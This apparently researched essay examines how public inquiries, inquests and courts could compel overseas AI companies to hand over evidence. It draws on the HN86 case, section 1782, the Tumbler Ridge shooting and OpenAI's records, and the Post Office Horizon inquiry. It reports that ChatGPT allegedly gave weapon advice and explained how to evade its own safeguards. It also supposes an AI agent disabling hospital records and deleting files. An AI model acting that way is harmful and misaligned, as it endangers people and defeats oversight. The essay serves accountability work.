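The Grenfell inquiry sent the three absent witnesses formal notices under section 21 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, although Millett told the panel that no one could enforce them in France or Germany. Other inquiries had also assumed they could not compel people abroad. The chair of the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing thought he could not even serve a notice outside the UK, and recommended changing the law.

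A British court first heard full argument on the question in the High Court case *UCPI DL v Sir John Mitting* (2026). The chair of an inquiry into undercover policing had sent a notice to a former police manager known as HN86, who had lived overseas for about 25 years and refused to testify in London or by video. The inquiry had offered him anonymity, screens, voice distortion and, later, a room in a British embassy.

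The judges ruled that the notice was lawful. In their view, the offence of ignoring a notice takes place largely where the witness should have been: "where there should be a witness, there is an empty chair". So it didn't matter that HN86 lived abroad. The witness's nationality would not have mattered either, according to *Can a statutory public inquiry compel an overseas witness to attend*, an article by TLT, the law firm that provides the policing inquiry's solicitor. On that reasoning, the chair of a British inquiry could lawfully send a notice to an American engineer who had never lived in the UK. TLT expects the ruling to help inquiries get documents from abroad too, although the case concerned oral evidence.

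However, the judges distinguished the power to make a legal demand from the power to enforce it. Under international law, a state may not arrest people or enforce an order for documents on another state's territory without its permission. UK Human Rights Blog's *Issuing notices to witnesses overseas to compel attendance* (2026) points out that ignoring a section 21 notice is also not an extraditable offence. UK Inquest Law Blog's *Summonsing reluctant witnesses* called the judgment a "hollow victory" for the chair.

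A notice would have more effect on someone who expects to visit Britain. In 2021 a High Court judge issued an arrest warrant for a witness called by the Manchester Arena Inquiry who had received a notice in the UK and then left, but the police could arrest him only if he came back. The chief executive of a large AI company probably has more reasons to visit London than a retired policeman, and would not want to risk arrest there, but an engineer who runs training jobs in California may never need to visit.

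In the HN86 case the inquiry's lawyer also argued that a panel could consider a deliberate refusal when drawing inferences. If a developer refused to hand over its safety tests, a panel might infer that the results were bad. But the panel would still not know which test the model had failed or how the failure led to the accident.

Parliamentary committees have the same problem, because a parliament's officers cannot arrest someone abroad. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic stayed away from the Australian Senate's hearing, and a summons would have mattered only if they later travelled to Australia.

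### An inquiry that needs evidence from San Francisco

Suppose an AI agent disables the records systems of several British hospitals and patients die. The government sets up a statutory inquiry. The agent's developer is a San Francisco company with a subsidiary in London. The chair wants the model's training logs, staff messages about a warning sign, and testimony from the engineer who ran the tests.

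The chair would probably begin with a notice to the London subsidiary, because British courts can enforce it. The subsidiary may control documents stored abroad. If its staff have a right to use the company's message archive, the chair can demand the relevant messages even if they are stored in Oregon. If the London office helped to train the model, it might also hold the logs, and the chair could require its engineers to give evidence, but a sales office would probably have neither logs nor engineers.

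American courts can take a broad view of which documents a company controls. In a case about highway contracts in Peru, Judge Lewis Liman of New York presumed that a company could get documents from its foreign affiliates if it wanted them for its business, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Orders Section 1782 Discovery for Peru Bribery Cases*. A British inquiry chair who could give orders only to the subsidiary would find that argument harder to use, because a sales office cannot normally order its parent to hand over training records.

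The chair could send further notices directly to the parent company and the engineer. After the HN86 ruling, these notices would probably be lawful, at least for testimony, but neither the company nor the engineer would face punishment in California for ignoring them.

### Letters of request and criminal assistance

The chair would need help from American authorities to force anyone in San Francisco to act. A traditional method is a letter of request, or letter rogatory, in which a court in one country asks a court in another to take evidence from a witness. The Hague Evidence Convention sets a standard procedure for these requests in civil and commercial cases.

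Article 23 of the convention lets a country refuse letters that seek pre-trial disclosure of documents. Most member countries, including the UK and Australia, have made declarations to that effect, but the United States has not, according to *Obtaining Evidence Abroad*, a chapter on international cooperation. A well-drafted British request for the staff messages might therefore have a better chance in the United States than an American request would have in Britain.

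The obstacle is the inquiry's status, because letters of request exist for judicial proceedings. The policing inquiry's lawyer told the High Court that the Inquiries Act provides no procedure for using the Hague Convention. A chair could try asking the High Court to send a letter on the inquiry's behalf. But American courts carry out such letters, also called letters rogatory, under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, as the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 286 Assisting Foreign Prosecutors* explains. That statute has its own test for who can receive help, and a letter from the High Court would not necessarily meet it.

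Criminal investigators have a stronger option because mutual legal assistance treaties commit governments to gather evidence for one another's criminal cases. According to Funk's (2014) guide for American judges, federal courts oversee how requests to the United States are carried out. Where a treaty is broader than section 1782, requests under it use that section's procedure without its limits, according to the Department of Justice's manual. If British detectives were investigating the hospital deaths, they might be able to get the logs, the messages and a statement from the engineer.

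An inquiry could rarely make such a request itself, because it is not a criminal investigation. It would have to wait for the police to obtain the evidence and then share it, as they did over Grenfell. That would cause delays, since prosecutors may not want evidence made public before a trial. Treaties also commonly restrict how the receiving country can use the material, so the British government might need American permission to pass it on.

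This route works best when someone has deliberately used a model to commit a crime, because the police then have a suspect and a clear reason to ask for records. If the agent attacked the hospitals without instructions, there may be no obvious crime to investigate, as in the Medicare case. If detectives suspected the company's staff of gross negligence, the engineer could refuse to answer questions when the answers might be incriminating.

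### Section 1782 and the Manitoba commission

Section 1782 looks almost ideal for an inquiry. A federal district court can order anyone who lives or "is found" in its district to testify or hand over documents "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal". The tribunal or "any interested person" can make the request. Hunt (2024) notes in *For Use in a Foreign or International Tribunal* that American rules for obtaining evidence are broader than those of most countries. Requests under the section have more than tripled in a decade.

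In 1973, a court in San Francisco considered whether a public inquiry counts as a "tribunal". The Canadian province of Manitoba had set up a commission of inquiry into a multi-million-dollar forestry and industrial complex in the northern town of The Pas. The commissioners wanted evidence from James Zeigler, who was in Tiburon, near San Francisco. The chief justice of Manitoba's Court of Queen's Bench sent a letter of request, and in February the American court authorised the commissioners to take the evidence. They served Zeigler with a subpoena, and he asked the court to cancel it.

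Judge Wollenberg of the District Court for the Northern District of California decided for Zeigler in *In re Letters of Request to Examine Witnesses* (1973). The commission's job was to find facts, report them and make recommendations. It had extensive powers, including jailing an uncooperative witness for up to a month, but it could not make a binding decision about anyone's rights, which the judge considered the essential power of a tribunal. The commission had argued that Manitoba law treated it as a court, but the judge replied that its function mattered more than its name. He added that the commissioners had cited no case in which an American court had helped a foreign commission of inquiry.

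The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind district courts in California, upheld the decision later that year. In *United States v. Sealed 1* (2000), which concerned a Russian tax investigation, the court cited the Manitoba ruling as a source of its rule that a foreign investigation "must relate to a judicial or quasi-judicial controversy".

This is an awkward precedent for a British inquiry. Millett had argued that the French blocking statute probably did not apply because the Grenfell inquiry was not a court and could not decide liability. The same facts would count against an inquiry that wanted help in California. A French investigating magistrate looking into the hospital deaths would have a better chance, because Judge Wollenberg accepted that Congress had meant to include such magistrates.

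Manitoba failed because Judge Wollenberg concluded that he lacked the power to help, not because he was hostile to the commission. He wrote in a footnote that if he had had that power, he would have let the subpoena stand, provided that Zeigler received reasonable pay for his time.

### Whether later law has changed the answer

The best modern argument for an inquiry comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc.* (2004). Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) had complained to the European Commission that Intel, a rival chipmaker, was breaking competition law. AMD then asked a court in California to make Intel produce documents. Intel objected that the Commission was only investigating.

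The Supreme Court decided that the law allowed AMD's request. Congress had rewritten section 1782 in 1964 to cover administrative and quasi-judicial proceedings as well as courts. The foreign proceeding did not have to be under way or even imminent. The majority quoted a Senate report that mentioned help for a foreign "proceeding or investigation" of a "criminal, civil, administrative, or other nature". A lawyer for a British inquiry could use that passage to argue that Congress had investigations like public inquiries in mind.

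But Manitoba's lawyers had relied on the same language. Judge Wollenberg had answered that it concerned the procedure for requests that already qualified, and that although a tribunal might investigate, not every investigator was a tribunal. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Intel* is compatible with his answer. The European Commission could find a company liable and impose penalties, and the Court required that a "dispositive ruling" by the Commission be "within reasonable contemplation". A British inquiry panel cannot make such a ruling because it cannot rule on liability.

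In 1996 Congress added "criminal investigations conducted before formal accusation" to section 1782. The amendment confirmed that foreign criminal investigators can get help before anyone is charged, as the Russians did in 2000, but it does not mention inquiries. Even some criminal investigations may fall outside the section. In the Peruvian case, Judge Liman refused help with a money-laundering investigation that was still preliminary and had no judge assigned.

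In 2022 the Supreme Court narrowed the law further, holding unanimously in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* that a tribunal must be "a governmental or intergovernmental adjudicative body", as Hunt recounts. That case was about private arbitrators. An official inquiry would easily satisfy the governmental half of the test, but it would fail the adjudicative half for the same reason that Manitoba's commission did. An inquiry's lawyers could still ask the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, since the Supreme Court has not ruled on a body of this kind, but they would probably lose.

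Bereaved families might be able to obtain evidence that the inquiry could not. If they sued the developer in an English court, that court would plainly be a tribunal under section 1782, and they could apply in San Francisco for evidence as interested persons. They could apply before suing if the case was in reasonable contemplation. The American judge would still have discretion to refuse, and might if the application looked like a way to get round the section's limits. The judge could also forbid the families to pass the documents on. In the Peruvian case, Judge Liman relied on Peru's assurance that it would use the documents only in three criminal proceedings.

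The families would also need patience. AMD complained about Intel in October 2000, and the lower courts had still not decided whether AMD should receive any documents when the Supreme Court ruled in June 2004. A magistrate judge had found its request "overbroad". An application for every log from a model's training would face the same objection. The families would therefore need to know roughly which test or training run mattered, and the company might be the only source of that information.

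### Why the company might cooperate anyway

The chair could still ask the company to help voluntarily. Section 1782 expressly allows people in the United States to give evidence voluntarily for foreign proceedings, and the United States has no general blocking statute like the French one. The company could object that the logs contain trade secrets or that its messages might be used against it in lawsuits. But it could not easily claim, as Arconic did, that its own country's law prevented it from answering any commercial or technical question.

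The company would also have reasons to cooperate. It may want to keep selling to British hospitals and banks, and a ministry deciding whether to renew a contract would notice if the supplier had refused to explain a fatal accident. Public criticism might also worry its customers elsewhere. But the threat of losing the British market is strong only if the company believes the government would carry it out, and a government whose own departments rely on the model might hesitate.

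Schmidt's change of mind suggests that pressure on a company can work, though no one has shown what persuaded him. By January 2021 the French government had undermined the legal excuse, and the press had reported the refusals. He was still the subsidiary's president, and Arconic's solicitors were advising him. The three people who continued to refuse all seem to have left the company by then, and they had taken separate legal advice. Arconic said the three had made their own decisions.

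The San Francisco engineer could be in a similar position. Engineers often move between AI companies, and this engineer might work for a competitor by the time the inquiry began. The former employer could no longer order the engineer to attend, and a confidentiality agreement might discourage the engineer from giving evidence. The inquiry could offer to take evidence by video or in a closed session, and could ask the former employer to waive the agreement. If the engineer still refused, the chair would have no practical way to compel them.

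Voluntary cooperation would also leave the company some control over what the inquiry saw. It might send a senior executive, as OpenAI did in Australia, and provide a polished technical summary instead of the training logs and staff messages. The chair could propose that the inquiry's experts examine the original records at the company's office, which would reduce the risk to trade secrets. If the company agreed, the experts could check its summary against the records, but they would still need a way to tell whether the company had shown them all the relevant records.

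## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the records OpenAI held

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Within two weeks OpenAI confirmed that it had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June and had not told the police. The deaths and most of the witnesses were in Canada, but the people who decided not to tell the police worked for a company in San Francisco. Canadian investigators have therefore faced much the same problem that a British chair would face in the hospital example above.

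### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that polices much of the province. It decided the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and closed the account instead.

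According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leadership decided against it. Edelson, an American law firm that was pressing OpenAI to disclose more, relied on press reports, so an inquiry would seek the employees' own messages.

Van Rootselaar got round the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI disclosed about two weeks after the shooting. The company had already contacted the RCMP by then. The provincial government says OpenAI met its officials on 11 February, in a meeting arranged before the shooting, and did not mention the account. According to SeekYourSounds, the company asked the province for a contact at the RCMP the next day. OpenAI's staff at the meeting may not have known about the account, but an inquiry could easily find out.

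### Who is investigating

Federal Conservative MPs and the provincial opposition soon called for an independent investigation. The premier, David Eby, promised either an inquest or a public inquiry once the police had finished, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). Several other proceedings have started since.

| Investigation | What it can get from OpenAI | State of play |
|---|---|---|
| RCMP investigation | It already has the chat transcripts, according to Eby | Still open in early December |
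| Coroner's inquest | Only what the company volunteers, according to the chief coroner | Ordered on 3 March, with no date set at the time |
| Provincial privacy commissioner | Documents, by order | OpenAI is challenging the order in court |
| Lawsuits in California | Documents and testimony, under the court's rules | A judge has ordered the release of most of the chats; OpenAI wants the cases dismissed |
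| Public inquiry | Records in California only with the company's consent or an American court's help | A minister called it a possibility in March |

OpenAI has volunteered some information. It approached the RCMP, wrote to the federal minister responsible for AI, and attended a meeting the minister had called. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. But the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI refused to give the shooter's chat history to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

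### The inquest

British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered the inquest three weeks after the shooting. He acted under section 18 of the province's Coroners Act, and a jury of five to seven people will hear the evidence, according to the BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026). In many cases of AI-related death, an inquest will probably be the first public hearing, because a coroner can order one without waiting for a government to decide whether to hold an inquiry.

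According to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026), Baidwan said that he could not compel OpenAI to take part because it is an American firm, but that most businesses cooperate because it is in their interest. He also said that the timing would depend on the investigations by the police and his own office.

The lack of power matters less for the chats than for OpenAI's internal messages. In February Eby said that the police had the chat transcripts and suggested that the public would eventually see them through some kind of inquiry, according to CP24 (2026). The coroner could ask the RCMP for them, much as the Grenfell inquiry got Arconic's documents from the Metropolitan Police. He would need to check that the RCMP's copy covered both accounts. The police are much less likely to have the messages in which OpenAI's staff argued about the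 June referral, so he would depend on the company for those.

The inquest will also cover much besides AI, including mental health care, how Van Rootselaar got her guns, and services in remote communities. Baidwan's list of topics mentioned AI in connection with how online platforms and the police share information. That wording clearly covers OpenAI's decision not to call the RCMP. It may not cover what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar, although Baidwan left room for other systemic factors.

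This breadth is useful when a death has several causes, because the same jury can consider a missed warning from an AI company alongside missed warnings from a clinic or a police station. It helps much less in a technical dispute. If OpenAI told the jury that its safeguards had worked as designed, the jurors would need independent experts and the company's test results to judge whether that was true. Baidwan has also stressed that an inquest does not find fault, so families who want OpenAI held responsible will need another process.

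### The privacy commissioner's order

The office of British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Michael Harvey, asked OpenAI for information about its policies, its practices and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September, and OpenAI then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

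The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, and whether that use was appropriate in the circumstances. The office says this includes the possibility that the replies influenced behaviour. Privacy law therefore lets a Canadian official examine the chatbot's effect on the attacker, which the inquest's announced scope may leave out. But the commissioner could find that OpenAI used the attacker's information inappropriately without deciding whether the replies led to the shooting.

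An earlier case supports the commissioner's jurisdiction. The commissioner's office ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting British Columbians' personal information. Clearview argued that the province's law did not apply to it, but the provincial Supreme Court upheld the order, as the law firm BLG (2025) reports.

But this route can be slow. Four Canadian privacy offices, including British Columbia's, began a separate joint investigation of ChatGPT in May 2023 and published the results in May 2026, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Clearview was still fighting British Columbia's order in June 2026, when the Supreme Court of Canada's docket listed its request for an appeal. If OpenAI litigates for as long, Harvey may not see the documents for years. And if the company lost and still refused, a Canadian court would find it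 as hard as a British one to enforce its orders in California.

### The lawsuits in California

The province sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, after the company refused to share the chats. By then, survivors, witnesses and victims' families had filed 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that Eby blamed the company for the newer claims, saying it had walked away from mediation. A successful mediation might have compensated people sooner, but it could also have kept the evidence private.

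OpenAI argued that the lawsuits belonged in Canada because the police officers, mental health workers, school officials and much of the evidence about causes were there, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* summarises the motion). This is a reasonable point, and Canadian investigators have the same problem in reverse with OpenAI. But about eight weeks later the company was in a Canadian court, challenging the privacy commissioner's demand for documents. The two positions are legally compatible, but if both succeeded, the families would have to seek OpenAI's records from abroad and the commissioner might not get the documents at all.

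On 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that most of the chats become public on 8 December, almost ten months after the shooting. OpenAI and Altman had asked her to keep them sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes how she dealt with their arguments:

- OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law. The judge called the reference "vague" and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest.
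- The company pointed to the continuing police investigation, but the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything. The provincial government wanted the chats released.
- OpenAI also relied on the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge found that it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The last of these arguments matters most for future inquiries. If the Act covered chatbots, an AI company could tell a foreign panel that American law stopped it from sharing a user's conversations, much as Arconic relied on the French blocking statute. The judge's finding weakens that excuse, but she was ruling on whether to seal documents in one case, and another court could disagree.

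Judge Corley sits in the Northern District of California, the court that refused to help Manitoba's commission of inquiry in 1973. If a public inquiry in British Columbia asked the same court for OpenAI's records, it would have to overcome that precedent. The province avoided this problem by suing as an injured party. The province's lawyers may also be able to question OpenAI's staff under oath, which neither the coroner nor the commissioner can be sure of doing.

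A lawsuit is an unreliable substitute for an inquiry. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that "conversations with AI" deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If the judge agrees, or the plaintiffs settle, the cases may end before anyone testifies. The plaintiffs' lawyers also need to prove negligence, so they have little reason to examine any mistakes that Canadian police or doctors made.

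### Why OpenAI did not call the police

A panel with OpenAI's internal records could probably establish who saw the warning, what the policy was and who made the final decision. The reasons for that decision should be in the messages and in the memories of about a dozen people. The panel could also find out when the second account appeared and whether the company's systems ever flagged it.

OpenAI has given two main reasons for not alerting the police. It judged that there was no imminent and credible risk, and it tries not to report users too readily because an unannounced police visit can distress a young person. Privacy is also a concern, since people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some might stop if they thought a dark remark would get them reported. A company with more than a billion users could also send the police so many false alarms that officers missed the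 real threats.

The province replies in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Some of OpenAI's own staff reportedly wanted to make that call. Van Rootselaar's second account also shows that a ban alone did little to prevent further access to ChatGPT.

Both sides could be partly right. Van Rootselaar attacked more than seven months after the ban, so OpenAI's staff may have applied the policy correctly when they found no imminent risk in June. In that case, the policy itself would be the problem. To judge it, a panel would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI had banned for similar content, how many it had reported, and what became of those users. Reporting every such account would have been easy if there were twenty a year, but the company's worry about over-reporting would be much more justified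 if there were fifty thousand. OpenAI is probably the only organisation that could supply the figures.

It is harder to say whether a report to the RCMP would have prevented the shooting, but most of the evidence is in British Columbia. The inquest could ask RCMP officers what they would have done with a report in June 2025, what they already knew about the shooter, and whether they could have removed any guns. Their answers would be partly guesswork, and they might have their own reasons to say that a report would or would not have changed anything.

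### Whether the chatbot's replies contributed

The magazine Mother Jones published two accounts of the conversations in the autumn. It reported that ChatGPT had praised a weapon accessory Van Rootselaar had made, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. The November article relied on several unnamed sources. The release on 8 December should let the public check some of this, but Judge Corley excluded the conversations about weapons and explosives, so the public may not be able to check the reports of practical help. An inquiry panel could read the excluded conversations in a closed session.

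Investigators would have a better chance of tracing practical help than encouragement. If the chatbot suggested a change to a device, police could examine the device to see whether the shooter had made the change and used it in the attack. They could then ask an expert whether she could easily have found the same advice elsewhere.

No physical evidence would show whether the chatbot's praise made the shooter more willing to kill, and she is dead, so nobody can ask her. OpenAI had flagged her for violent content in June 2025, which suggests that the later conversations did not create her interest in violence, although they may have strengthened it. If she left diaries, searches or messages to friends, they might show whether her plans changed after particular replies. Even then, a panel could not be sure what she would have done without those replies.

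If OpenAI still has the version of the model the shooter used, experts could run it on similar conversations. That would show whether the replies she received were typical or a rare lapse, but not how they affected her. A panel could still conclude that the replies were dangerous and that the safeguards should have blocked them, without deciding whether she would have attacked the school anyway.

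## The Post Office Horizon inquiry and a private supplier's software

In Britain, a former judge and a team of lawyers have already had to work out how a private company's software went wrong. Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, an accounting system that the state-owned Post Office began installing in its branches in about September 1999. Bugs sometimes made money seem to be missing. The Post Office held the postmasters, who ran branches under contract, liable for these losses and prosecuted many of them. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, according to the first volume of the report by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). In 2019 a High Court judge accepted the main claims of about 555 people who had sued the Post Office, and the government then set up a non-statutory inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, the former judge. He thought at first that he could achieve a lot without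 legal powers, and the Post Office and Fujitsu's British company gave him substantial help. But in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and its judgment raised new questions for the inquiry. Williams therefore asked ministers to make the inquiry statutory, as he explained in its *Statement from the Chair, 19 May 2021*, and they did so from 1 June. The change mattered most in 2023, when the Post Office kept producing documents late and Williams could threaten it with prosecution.

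### An expert and 56,489 error tickets

The inquiry hired Charles Cipione, a managing director at the consultancy AlixPartners with more than thirty years' experience in IT. His instructions, set out in *Expert Witness Report of Charles Cipione* (Cipione, 2022), were first to explain Horizon to people with no technical background, including the chair. He also had to identify themes in the problems users had experienced up to the end of the national rollout, explain how staff had resolved or escalated them, and name the key individuals involved.

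Almost all his evidence consisted of records that Fujitsu's own staff had written between 1996 and 2000.

| Record | What it contained | Number | How Cipione used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinICLs | Tickets from Fujitsu's first system for logging errors | 56,489 | Searched by computer and read selectively |
| PEAKs | Tickets that Fujitsu had moved to a later system | 13,442, all of them also among the PinICLs | Searched by computer and read selectively |
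| Known error logs | Notes for support staff on the causes of faults and how to deal with them | 656 | Read all that he received |
| Management reports | Monthly and other reports, mostly for Fujitsu's managers | 105 | Read all, some of them several times |

Cipione's team had too many tickets to read one by one, so it converted them into searchable text and picked out the fields in which Fujitsu's staff had recorded the cause of each defect. Machine-learning software then grouped tickets on similar subjects, and reviewers chose which ones Cipione should read himself.

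Cipione, the inquiry's expert IT witness, found that branch accounts repeatedly failed to balance. Fujitsu's staff had attributed 45% of errors to Horizon's design or development, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry's expert IT witness 'troubled' by his findings*. Others came from hardware faults or poor training. When the inquiry's lead lawyer, Jason Beer, asked about the data the Post Office had used to prosecute people, Cipione replied that its integrity "would be suspect".

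He reached these conclusions without studying Horizon's source code. He confirmed at the hearing that the inquiry had not asked him to (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *17 November 2022*).

His method had limits, and he listed most of them himself. The tickets covered only problems that had reached Fujitsu's third line of support. He never received the records of the first two lines, so he could not say how often postmasters had run into a given fault. Staff had deleted some of the known error logs, and he did not know why. He saw little of the Post Office's side of events. Fujitsu also chose December 2000 as the cut-off date for the tickets, but the Post Office went on prosecuting postmasters until 2013, so his analysis does not directly cover the software behind the later prosecutions.

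Fujitsu cooperated, but its mistakes still slowed Cipione's work. It sent 17,537 tickets with their entries in the wrong order and had to produce them again. Two databases that held the tickets in a more usable form arrived so late that Cipione used them for only part of his analysis. He decided not to investigate them fully because that would have delayed the inquiry.

### What the engineers added

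The tickets showed that Horizon had a great many errors, but not why. Much of the explanation came from an internal report and the people who had worked on the software.

A Fujitsu task force had examined the part of Horizon that recorded sales at the counter. David McDonnell, a former development manager who helped write the task force's report, told the inquiry that the team responsible for this part was the "joke of the building" and included unqualified staff, according to Computer Weekly. The task force said developers had written the design documents to match code that already existed. Its report reproduced some of this code, including six lines that only changed the sign of a number.

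Beer showed the extract to Cipione, who called it "terrible code" and said that one line would have been enough. Cipione had not known about the task force's report when he wrote his own. He told the inquiry that a lack of proper design would explain why so many errors had appeared, and why another seemed to appear whenever someone fixed one. So the lawyers obtained a convincing technical explanation by checking an expert's analysis of tickets against the engineers' documents and testimony, without having to trace each fault through the code.

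The inquiry could not understand every decision from documents alone. Before the rollout, the Post Office and Fujitsu kept a list of faults that might stop the Post Office from accepting the system, including one that concerned the integrity of Horizon's accounts. They agreed to go ahead before anyone had fixed that fault in the software, and Cipione could not tell from the papers how they later came to close the issue. An expert could say that the decision was a bad idea, but the inquiry would need to question the people who made it to find out their reasons.

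The inquiry prepared for such questioning in writing. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whom the police were investigating over his role in the scandal, first answered its questions in a 75-page statement. Lawyers for the postmasters and other participants could read it and the related documents, then propose questions for the hearing. This procedure helps lawyers question an engineer on technical matters because people who know the software can suggest what to ask, but it works only if everyone gets the documents in time.

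### Late documents and lost hearings

Jenkins was due to testify in May 2023. Shortly beforehand, he decided not to rely on his right against self-incrimination, and the inquiry moved his evidence to 6 July so he could write his statement. On the night of 4 July, the Post Office sent the inquiry 95 documents about him that it should already have produced. At 10.32 pm on 5 July, it said it had found another 4,767 documents that might be relevant, many of them probably duplicates. The next morning's hearing lasted 16 minutes (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2023). Beer called the situation "grossly unsatisfactory", and Williams postponed Jenkins's evidence again.

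The immediate causes were that people searching the Post Office's files had not checked attachments and other related documents, and that a step meant to remove duplicates had also removed relevant material.

Williams then postponed all the witnesses due in the next two weeks. He could have heard them on schedule and recalled them if more documents turned up, but he thought witnesses generally gave more useful evidence when they gave it all at once. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Further Directions in relation to late disclosure from Post Office Limited* (2023), he also announced that every future request to the Post Office would be a compulsory notice under section 21.

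The disclosure failures continued in November 2023, when the Post Office revealed that a change of email software had left some messages out of its searches. It had some 22,000 emails to check for one witness, the former investigator David Posnett, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Witness evidence delayed due to further Post Office disclosure failings*. The inquiry postponed evidence from Posnett and another investigator, and then from a former Post Office lawyer. Jenkins also lost his next hearing dates. He still had no new date by late November, according to the inquiry's *New hearing dates confirmed for key witnesses*.

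Many postmasters believed that the Post Office was obstructing the inquiry on purpose, but Williams said he would keep an open mind. If the failures were accidental, the threat of prosecution could do only so much, because it would not help the Post Office find its own emails. Still, the inquiry's persistence had some success. Beer said that the Post Office had apparently not disclosed the missing emails in the 2019 litigation or the criminal appeals, so the inquiry was pursuing evidence that earlier courts had never seen.

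An AI developer would have to search emails as well as the records of many training and test runs. Most runs of the same test look nearly identical, so a careless attempt to remove duplicates could discard the one run in which the model misbehaved. The inquiry would need someone on its staff who understood the company's record storage well enough to ask how it had searched those records.

### The findings so far, and Fujitsu's part in them

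The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) reported 226 days of hearings and 298 witnesses who testified in person. Williams has published only one volume of the report so far, on 8 July 2025. Volume 1 concentrates on what happened to the victims and on their compensation. Williams estimates in it that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation schemes at the time of publication.

The introduction also gives Williams's first conclusions about who knew of the faults. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that were not real. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known the same about the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as that version was in use. Employees of both organisations also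 knew that the version that replaced it had similar faults. Williams called the behaviour of both organisations "wholly unacceptable".

Williams heard the evidence himself, but he left his detailed reasons for these conclusions to later volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), he said that the other five volumes would come out together and that he was still "some months away" from finishing. He had misjudged how long it would take to analyse the evidence, and he was still sending out warning letters. In mid-November 2026, more than five years after the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry became statutory, its website still offered only Volume 1. Police were waiting for the final report before recommending charges to prosecutors, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, an article on Post Office Scandal, a website about the case.

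Post Office branches still use a version of Horizon, so even late findings about it can have some practical use. An AI developer, by contrast, might have retired its model by the time an inquiry published its findings. Williams wrote that he had at first assumed the current version of Horizon was much more reliable, but that evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters had since given him reason to doubt this.

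Williams also tried to hold Fujitsu's Japanese parent responsible. In Volume 1, he recommended that Fujitsu, the Post Office and the government publish a report by 31 October 2025 on plans for restorative justice, meaning efforts to repair the harm to victims. He specified that "Fujitsu" included both Fujitsu Services Limited, the British business, and Fujitsu Limited, the Japanese parent. But this was only a recommendation, and in 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

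### Investigating what people knew

The Horizon inquiry is a strong argument for using inquiries to investigate AI companies. Software errors created false losses in postmasters' accounts, but most of the harm came from how people responded to those losses. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the system arrived. If the Post Office had believed them, it could have corrected their accounts, and the bugs would have been only a nuisance. Instead, it insisted for years that the data was right and took postmasters to court.

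An inquiry can investigate this kind of failure without a full explanation of the software. To show that a manager ignored a warning, a lawyer needs the warning, proof that the manager received it, and a record of what the manager did next. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry promised in its *End of year newsletter* (2025) that its final report would cover "who knew what and when". Judges and barristers are used to answering such questions.

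An inquiry could use the same approach to establish what OpenAI's staff said to one another before they reported the Medicare breach, or when they decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. If the agent in the hospital example had deleted files during testing, a panel with internal messages and sworn testimony could find out who knew and why they released it anyway. The panel could show that the release was reckless without explaining why the model deleted the files.

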